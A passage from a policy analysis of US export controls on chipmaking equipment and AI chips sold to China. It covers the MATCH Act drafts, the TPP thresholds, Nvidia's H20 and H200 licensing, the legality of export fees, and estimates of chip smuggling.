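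Maintenance was already part of the case for controls before October 2022. CSIS quotes the 2021 commission's argument that restricting immersion lithography would limit Chinese firms' ability "to repair or replace existing equipment". Repair became more important after the purchases of 2023, because a ban on new sales does not affect machines already in China.

### Exemptions for equivalent controls

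In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over certain less precise immersion lithography machines with any American content if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, unless the exporting country had the machine on its own control list. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for these machines, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

The December 2024 rules extended this idea to much more equipment. They exempted tools shipped from about thirty countries, most of them in Europe, from the one-chip version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. An exempt government keeps control over its own exporters, and a company deals with one licensing agency instead of two. BIS could remove the exemption if the government later dropped its controls.

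BIS also exempted countries that did not have matching rules. In December 2024 the EU had no common controls on most of this equipment, and only some of its members had national ones. BIS therefore seems to have exempted many countries either because it expected them to adopt controls later or because they made few of the relevant tools. Japan announced more controls in January 2025, and Dutch controls on measurement equipment followed in April. This timing is consistent with the two governments adding controls in return for the exemption, although both had also expanded their lists in September 2024, before the exemption existed.

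South Korea was not exempt. A South Korean company needed an American licence to sell an advanced etching tool to China, which BIS would normally refuse, while a Japanese competitor had to satisfy only its own government. This gave Seoul an incentive to adopt similar controls and regain authority over its exporters, but it had not done so by March 2025.

Washington may have weakened that incentive. Shortly after October 2022, the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment for their fabs in China. Alan Estevez said in February 2023 that the next arrangement would probably cap how advanced those fabs could become. South Korea's biggest chip companies therefore got relief without Seoul having to impose any controls in return. The South Korean companies left exposed in December 2024 were mostly smaller toolmakers.

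A country could qualify for the December 2024 exemption without restricting what its engineers did in China, so the exemption did not close the gap in controls on servicing chipmaking equipment there.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set a deadline for allied action.

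1. Within 60 days of enactment, BIS and the State Department, coordinating with the Defense and Energy departments, list the tools and factories that the law covers. A tool or component qualifies if American export rules can reach it and no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes a comparable one in high volume. The draft also names some tools outright, including every immersion DUV machine regardless of its precision.
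2. The factories on the list include those in China that make advanced chips, except existing ones that foreign companies own. They also include the factories of Huawei, Hua Hong, certain other chipmakers that Congress has already singled out, and every Chinese toolmaker, even if the factory makes nothing advanced.
3. American diplomats immediately start asking each ally that makes covered tools to refuse licences for sending them anywhere in China. The ally must also stop its companies from supplying or servicing the listed factories. It can use a different kind of rule if that has "the same practical effect".
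4. By day 150, the agencies either certify to Congress that every such ally has complied or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete and verifiable steps.
5. If an ally has not complied, the agencies must extend American jurisdiction to its tools. They can claim the whole machine or restrict the use of American components inside it. They must also refuse licences for servicing at listed factories and prohibit the ally's companies from supplying them.
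6. The agencies can lift these controls once the ally adopts its own. If the ally later weakens them, the American controls return within 60 days.

The law would expire after five years. It could cover a very wide range of goods, because it sets the threshold for controlled American content at zero and counts any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology. If Malaysia counted as a noncompliant ally, the Malaysian toolmaker in the earlier example could no longer sell its slightly less advanced tool to an unmarked fab.

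In April, Michael Baumgartner, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, offered a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June he proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill through the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | March draft | April substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
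| List of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days, after consulting allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licences for covered tools | Refusal | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Refusal | Licence required | Licence required |
| A tool is covered unless China's version is comparable to | The market leader's, at enactment | The market leader's | Those of American and allied suppliers |

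The revisions give allies more time and officials more discretion. Under the March draft, China's tools would be assessed as they stood on the day the law passed (last row). The later texts omit that date, so agencies could drop a tool from their annual list once Chinese companies caught up, unless the law names that tool.

The April substitute tightens one part of the March draft, under which the American controls return if an ally weakens its rules. The substitute adds that an ally can also weaken a control through its "licensing administration policies or practices", so a government that kept the rule but approved too many sales could lose its exemption.

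### From the House to the defence bill

Speaker Mike Johnson announced in *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the House had passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. The Senate was harder to predict. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December.

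Later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the final defence bill, which included a version of the act. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, said negotiators had softened the original, but that the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. If the final law kept the June version's 240-day period and took effect on 31 December 2026, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with an extension.

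### The argument for compulsion

The case for the MATCH Act holds only if China cannot replace the allies' tools soon, the allies are unlikely to close the remaining gaps in time on their own, Washington can make foreign companies comply, and the added restriction is worth the damage to cooperation.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". The quotation comes from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet hostile to the bill. Mast's claim is too sweeping, since Chinese fabs already own many foreign machines and SMIC has used DUV to make 7-nanometre chips. It is most plausible for new lithography machines. CSIS judged in early 2023 that the DUV machines of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's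 leading lithography company, were more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. The claim is weaker for etching and deposition, where Naura and AMEC are growing quickly. The bill's test of comparable Chinese production allows for this difference if officials apply it honestly.

Allies have done more by themselves to control goods than services. Their governments have expanded their control lists several times since 2023, so persuasion and exemption have worked reasonably well for goods. But neither approach has produced a Dutch or Japanese equivalent of the American rule on servicing, and the EU still has no entity list for chip companies. The bill's supporters can fairly say that these gaps have been visible since 2023.

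A deadline might again give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, though, as happened in 2023. They had about seven months between the January understanding and the start of the Dutch controls, and the later House texts would give them 240 days, or about eight months. Chinese companies have also been able to read the proposals since the spring of 2026. The drafters evidently saw the danger, because officials who want an extension would have to tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but this requirement would not apply to the original 240 days.

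Washington probably could make ASML comply. All three House texts let officials restrict American components as well as whole machines, and the April and June versions suggest DUV light sources as a candidate. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes these in San Diego. Wolf worries that companies will design out American parts, but the wide definition weakens their incentive to do so, because replacing most of the parts wouldn't free a machine from the controls if one chip is enough to cover it. A company might still want to depend less on American suppliers in case Washington cuts off its supply.

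Compliance could expose ASML to punishment by China, whose State Council issued regulations in April 2026 that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the bill put up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk. That looks like a worst case, because it is about a third of the 2025 revenue that TechInsights gives for ASML, while China has recently accounted for about a fifth of the company's net revenue, according to IO+. The figure also predates the softened December text. But even a fifth of its revenue would be a large loss for one company to suffer because of another country's law.

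### Sovereignty and a level playing field

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after talks in Washington in June, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML as the grounds.

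The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. Prime Minister Rob Jetten later called the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

An allied government can agree that Chinese chipmaking is dangerous and support an export control, but still object to a foreign deadline for it. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports for years. An ally may also want to approve some sales that Washington would refuse, such as a less precise machine for a factory that makes car chips.

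The bill's sponsors try to answer the objection by letting an ally keep its own licensing system if it adopts controls with the same practical effect. The June version adds consultation and lets officials keep their certifications confidential. These terms partly meet the objection, because the Netherlands would not have to pass a law that names China and could make concessions without announcing them. But it could choose only how to reach an outcome set by Washington. Under the clause on licensing practice, American officials could even treat a series of individual Dutch approvals as grounds for bringing back their own controls.

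Supporters also appeal to fairness. American toolmakers have lost sales and service work in China that Dutch and Japanese companies can still do, and the bill's stated aims include "a level global playing field". The complaint about the servicing gap is reasonable, but the April and June texts also forbid officials to use an extension in a way that harms the "technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones. A security law might include such a clause to keep American industry's support, but the clause makes it harder to convince allies that the controls have nothing to do with commercial advantage.

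Compulsion also has practical limits. BIS can monitor a few large companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, which have valuable business in the United States. Tracking hundreds of smaller European and Japanese suppliers of pumps, valves and lenses would be much harder without help from their governments. Those governments have the customs records and can inspect the companies, and they are more likely to look closely if they regard the control as their own.

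So far, Dutch ministers have responded to the threat by going to Washington mainly to stop the bill. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma's December trip as a last-minute effort. If the bill passes, the Dutch government will have a stronger reason to negotiate over servicing than it has had since 2023. It may then accept controls it would otherwise have refused, but be less willing to help Washington extend them.

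## Where the performance line is drawn, and whether to sell below it

Washington needs less help from allies to control finished AI chips than to control chipmaking machines. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule covers powerful chips that TSMC makes for anyone else. The harder problem was defining an AI chip. Phones, laptops and games consoles contain processors that can run some AI, so BIS needed a numerical test to separate data-centre chips from the rest.

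### Total processing performance and performance density

The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that a chip can theoretically perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The formula and manufacturers' data sheets both count this as two operations, so an exporter can apply the formula by multiplying the data sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

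The A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different number format. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The rule ignores the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for data in which half the numbers are zeros.

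The second test, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the processor's silicon, called the die. Only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later counts towards the area. The A100's die covers 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

### How the thresholds changed

| Date | What the rule covers |
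|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with a score of 4,800 or more that also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| October 2023, upper band (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, lower band (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with performance density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with performance density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
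| December 2024 (3A090.c) | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for controlled chips with TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |

The 2022 rule multiplied the same two quantities, though it didn't yet call the result TPP. It covered only chips that also had fast connections to other chips, which matter when thousands of chips train one model. The A100 exceeded the performance threshold by 4% and exactly met the threshold for connection speed.

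In 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections and added performance density. It wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one (Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues, 2023, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*). Suppose a designer cut an A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its performance density would still be 6.04, so the 2023 rule would catch it. Four equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule, but the buyer would have to connect more of them and would lose some speed.

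Exporters could sell chips in the lower band to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,300, so the company made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

The HBM control of December 2024 uses a third measure, memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. According to CSIS, the ban on sales to China starts above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The control list covers stacks from 2 upwards, but a licence exception allows direct sales of those below 3.3 to buyers who won't use them for AI chips. An early HBM2 stack moves 256 gigabytes a second from about 92 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.8. An HBM3 stack,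 the generation used in the H100, has a density of about 7. The control hinders Chinese chip designers because it applies to memory that companies sell separately. It doesn't cover the memory already inside an Nvidia processor.

### Three chips made for China

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to calculate both measures:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
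|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 to China because it had slowed their connections to other chips to 400 gigabytes a second. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced, so the 2022 rule did little to hinder buyers who could organise their work so that the chips exchanged less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The October 2023 rule covered both chips by dropping connection speed as a criterion.

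Nvidia then designed the H20 to avoid the new thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the lower band's limit of 2,400, and its performance density of 2.91 is below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The buyer pays for a die as large as the H100's but gets only 15% of its arithmetic speed. The performance density test practically forces this waste, because a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below 3.2. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure.

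BIS stopped the sale of the H20 in April 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter that required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. No change to the thresholds ever covered the H20.

BIS chose those criteria because TPP measures only arithmetic. The H20's memory is 19% faster than the H100's, which helps in inference. If one chip serves one user and must read all 70 gigabytes of a model's weights to produce each word fragment, an H100 can produce at most 48 fragments a second, an H20 57 and an H200 69. The H20 is faster than the H100 here even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. If the chip serves many users at once, it can reuse each weight it fetches, and arithmetic speed matters more. For training, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The H20 was therefore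 poor for training but good for some kinds of inference, and inference became more important as companies put their models into wide use.

### The H20 episode

The H20 made the question of whether to sell weaker chips at all urgent. In the April 2025 letter, officials cited a risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July the company said it was applying for licences and that the government had assured it of approval.

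John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, objected at once. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair* quotes him calling the H20 a powerful chip that played "a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. His claim is plausible for inference, but DeepSeek trained V3 on the earlier H800.

In August the administration began issuing licences on the understanding that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308, its chip for China. Chinese regulators had meanwhile summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, and the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

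### The H200 and the terms of January 2026

The H200 has the H100's full processor with more and faster memory, and BIS had required a licence for it from the start. President Trump's December 2025 decision went further than reopening the H20 trade, since the H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

The January 2026 rule moved such chips to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS probably set the limits to fit chips it had already decided to allow. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, still did not qualify for this review, as its B200 chip has a TPP of about 36,000.

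Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match a chip with a TPP of about 56,000, roughly that of Nvidia's best chip of 2025, compared with the H20 for the first ratio and the H200 for the second. The second ratio applies only if buyers can get H200s, which still need a licence.

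An exporter applying to sell a chip to China had to show that American customers had enough of it and that making it for China wouldn't take manufacturing capacity from them. Its total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the buyer also needed compliance procedures that included screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product.

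The conditions on supply protect American buyers and preserve the American lead in quantity, but they do little to control what a Chinese buyer does with the chips. Only the screening and the ban on military uses address that, and they depend largely on what buyers tell exporters and BIS. As a side effect, the testing requirement let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, because the chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan and would not otherwise need to enter the United States.

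AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by May and later approved others, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But in July Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was still "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

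By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the Chinese government was issuing import licences case by case in August, and most of what the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies wanted the computing power, but their government was trying to reduce the country's reliance on American suppliers.

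Nvidia's sales to China then rose, reaching $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she neither explained the decision nor said whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November. Either event may have influenced Nvidia, but Beijing's limits would have been reason enough to stop shipping.

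### How many chips Washington approved

Two days after Nvidia's announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. News reports put the total at 879,868, 879,000, "nearly 900,000" or about 800,000, and some also mentioned 272,000. All these figures come from the same BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026.

The exact total is 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD together, and the other totals are rounded versions of it. The 272,000 figure comes from a Bloomberg report of 19 November. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, explains that the figure covers only four buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The committee singled out these four companies because the Pentagon lists them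 as Chinese military companies.

The Nvidia licences itemised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) also total 272,000 chips, but for a different set of buyers. They include 75,000 chips for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and only half of Tencent's chips, because AMD was to supply the other half. EconoTimes also lists 300,000 AMD chips, in four lots of 75,000. Seven of the nine licences it itemises are for 75,000 chips, so BIS seems to have capped the number each buyer could get from each supplier.

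The tables mark every approved transaction "Approved, not shipped", so none of these totals includes deliveries. If an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion represents about 80,000 chips. That fits a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, which is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's approvals and sales. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, so Nvidia's approvals by 11 May can't have exceeded about 580,000. At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia reported selling. BIS approved more buyers after May, and Nvidia may not have booked most of the chips as sales, but the 600,000 figure could also be too high.

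The records support opposite conclusions about how careful BIS was. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved about one in four. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon concluded that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But BIS approved the requests from Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the 950,000 chips it wanted. A large part of the reduction therefore came from cutting one request, which suggests that BIS was limiting quantity more than judging certain buyers to be dangerous.

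Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, found it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list had received over 30% of the chips. That share is correct for approvals, but the records don't show deliveries. His point is also weakened by the timing, because only Tencent, which accounts for 17% of the total, was on the list when BIS issued the licences. The Pentagon had listed the other three in February, withdrawn that list and named them again in June. This doesn't excuse BIS entirely, since its officials had good reason to know what the Pentagon thought of those companies. Inquisitr reports that, according to the committee, the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application.

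### Do sales keep China dependent on American technology?

Supporters of selling weaker or older chips argue that denial would leave the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the idea more crudely in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The argument needs all of these premises:

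1. Chinese companies will buy American chips in large numbers if Washington allows it.
2. Those purchases will take business from Chinese chipmakers and slow their progress.
3. Developers who build on Nvidia's software will find it hard to leave.
4. The United States will gain more from this dependence than China gains from the computing power.

Applications for 3.4 million chips show that companies in China wanted them, but those companies also need Beijing's consent, and Beijing gave very little of it in 2025 and 2026. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing restricts imports because it fears dependence, which suggests that sales would create the dependence that supporters predict. This is a fair point about an open market, but the same fear makes Beijing unlikely to permit one. It can let in enough American chips to fill a temporary shortage, then shut them out when domestic factories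 catch up. Washington would then have supplied computing power without making China dependent on American chips in the long run.

**Competition with Chinese chipmakers.** An imported chip takes a sale from a Chinese company only if that company had a chip to sell. Those who favour denial say that manufacturing capacity limits China's output, so companies such as Huawei can sell whatever they make and every H200 adds to China's total. Supporters of sales answer that competition affects the next generation of Chinese chips, because a company that expects to lose customers to Nvidia will earn less and may invest less, and engineers get better at designing chips when demanding customers use them. This argument would be strong for an ordinary industry, but it is weaker for one that the Chinese state has subsidised since 2014 and can protect by refusing import licences. The effect on Chinese chipmakers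 is probably real but small while factory capacity limits their output, and it would grow if that limit eased.

**Software.** Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform the company has developed since 2006. Moving a large program to another manufacturer's chips can mean rewriting its most heavily used parts and finding new bugs, and the program may run slowly at first. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider CUDA and its libraries generally as important as the hardware features they analyse.

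But leaving CUDA is harder for some developers than for others. A university group with three programmers may never move, while a company that plans to spend billions on chips can pay hundreds of engineers to do it. Switching is also easier now that most developers write in frameworks such as PyTorch, which hide much of the difference between chips. China's biggest AI companies, which matter most to the argument, are also the best able to switch. They can use Nvidia chips for urgent training and Chinese chips for simpler tasks until the Chinese software is good enough. Developers also have reason to stay on CUDA even without new sales, since Chinese companies still own the Nvidia chips they bought before the controls, and many have rented others abroad.

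The Trump administration argues that the chips it sells are generations behind the latest technology, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports. That is true of each chip, but a developer can make up for some of the difference by using more of them. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for the H100, 75,000 H200s, one buyer's allowance from one supplier, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days if they shared the work perfectly. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power in May 2026 was equivalent to 20 million H100s. All 879,868 chips together would equal about 5% of that, and the full 3.4 million would have equalled nearly a fifth.

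Rasgon's description of the H200 shipments as "a rounding error" is right for what Nvidia delivered but would not be right for what companies wanted to deliver. The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research also depends on volume. The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, too little to affect its research budget much, but sales of 3.4 million chips at $30,000 each would bring in about $100 billion. The policy can bring large commercial benefits only if it also gives China a large amount of computing power.

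Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, bases his case for denying sales on military risk. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks*, he says that "Advanced chips absolutely shift military advantage", while accepting that not every chip sale is a military one. His AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block individual sales, as it can with arms exports. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

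Supporters of sales value dependence partly as leverage, because Washington could threaten to cut China off. But chips that have already arrived keep working for years, so a cut-off would limit growth more than current use. The threat also conflicts with the policy meant to create the dependence, because it gives Washington leverage only if customers believe the supply might stop, and customers who believe that have less reason to build on American chips. The H20 was a small-scale test of this. BIS halted sales for about four months, and when it allowed them again, the Chinese government steered companies away from the chip.

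The argument for selling chips to keep China dependent would be strongest if Washington allowed steady sales and Beijing left its market open, but neither government has done so. Denying chips helps Chinese chipmakers by leaving their customers without foreign alternatives, but Beijing can do the same by restricting imports, as it did in 2026. On the record so far, the case for denying chips as powerful as the H200 is stronger than the case for selling them to create dependence. The two cases are closer for the H20, because it added little to China's ability to train large models, though it was considerably useful for inference.

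### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The 15% share of H20 revenue looks unlawful on two grounds. ECRA provides that "No fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exported cargo because the tax rose with the value of the goods, not with the exporter's use of the harbour. The government may charge exporters for a service if the fee roughly matches what the service costs, but a 15% share of revenue is unrelated to the cost of reviewing an application.

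The best defence of the 15% share is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it, whereas a tax is compulsory, and that BIS could have refused the licences altogether. But a company that can't sell without a licence, or get a licence without paying, has little real choice. Courts have also often held that the government can't make a benefit conditional on something the Constitution forbids it to demand. The administration might argue that the share was payment for changing its policy, not a fee for considering an application. That argument fits ECRA's wording better than its evident purpose, and doesn't answer the constitutional objection. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

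The 25% charge on the H200 has a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Nvidia's chips are subject to the tariff when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. An import tariff isn't a licence fee, so ECRA's ban doesn't obviously apply, and the constitutional ban is on export taxes.

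A court could still treat the tariff as a tax on exports. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country. In 1901 the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on export shipping documents because it amounted to a tax on the exports themselves. A challenger could say the same of a tariff on chips that enter the United States only to be tested and sent on. It is also odd for the government to treat these imports as a threat to national security when it has licensed them for sale to China. The government would answer that judges have long given presidents wide discretion under Section 232, and that it taxes the chips on arrival, before anyone exports them. The tariff is more likely than the 15% share to survive a legal challenge, but it could still fail.

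Congress could remove part of the problem by repealing ECRA's ban on fees, but authorising a tax on exports would require a constitutional amendment.

The companies that paid are the most obvious plaintiffs, but until November 2026 they had good reason not to sue, because winning might have ended the sales. Nvidia now has less to lose, and if it paid 25% on the full $2.4 billion, a successful claim for that quarter alone would be worth $600 million.

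## Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power

A Chinese company that can't get a licence for Nvidia's best chips may still be able to use them. Suppose it wants 1,000 Blackwell chips that a dealer holds in Malaysia. If the dealer ships them to Shenzhen without a licence, that is diversion, or smuggling, and it breaks American law. If the company's Singapore subsidiary buys them for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, the chips never enter China, but the sale has needed a licence since 2023. If a Malaysian operator buys the chips and rents time on them to the Chinese company over the internet, the arrangement generally needed no licence until November 2026.

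Customs officers can catch a smuggled server at a border, but border checks don't help with a rented server, which is at its declared location. Only the data centre's customer records show who is using it.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS used public reports to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the prices it quoted, about $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 16,000 chips.

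Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much higher figure in *No Red Flags*, an article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells supply chain data. They say more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s, or perhaps 750,000 Blackwell chips. That is between 5% and 9% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count for May 2026.

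Their basic method is to count the chips that leave the factories, subtract those in known data centres outside China, and infer that much of the difference went to China. Most of this data is private, but they also use public customs records. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap comes from a difference in accounting, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped first. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

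The prices are better evidence. The customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If every server held eight AI chips, that would be roughly 200,000 to 250,000 chips. Some of them may have been H200s that BIS had licensed, so the smuggled number could be lower. It could also be higher, because Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-export from the United States, though they don't publish their evidence.

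The customs data are strong evidence that smuggling in 2026 was more than trivial, but they don't establish the 1.5-gigawatt total. That figure has no published range and depends on how many data centres SemiAnalysis has failed to find elsewhere.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

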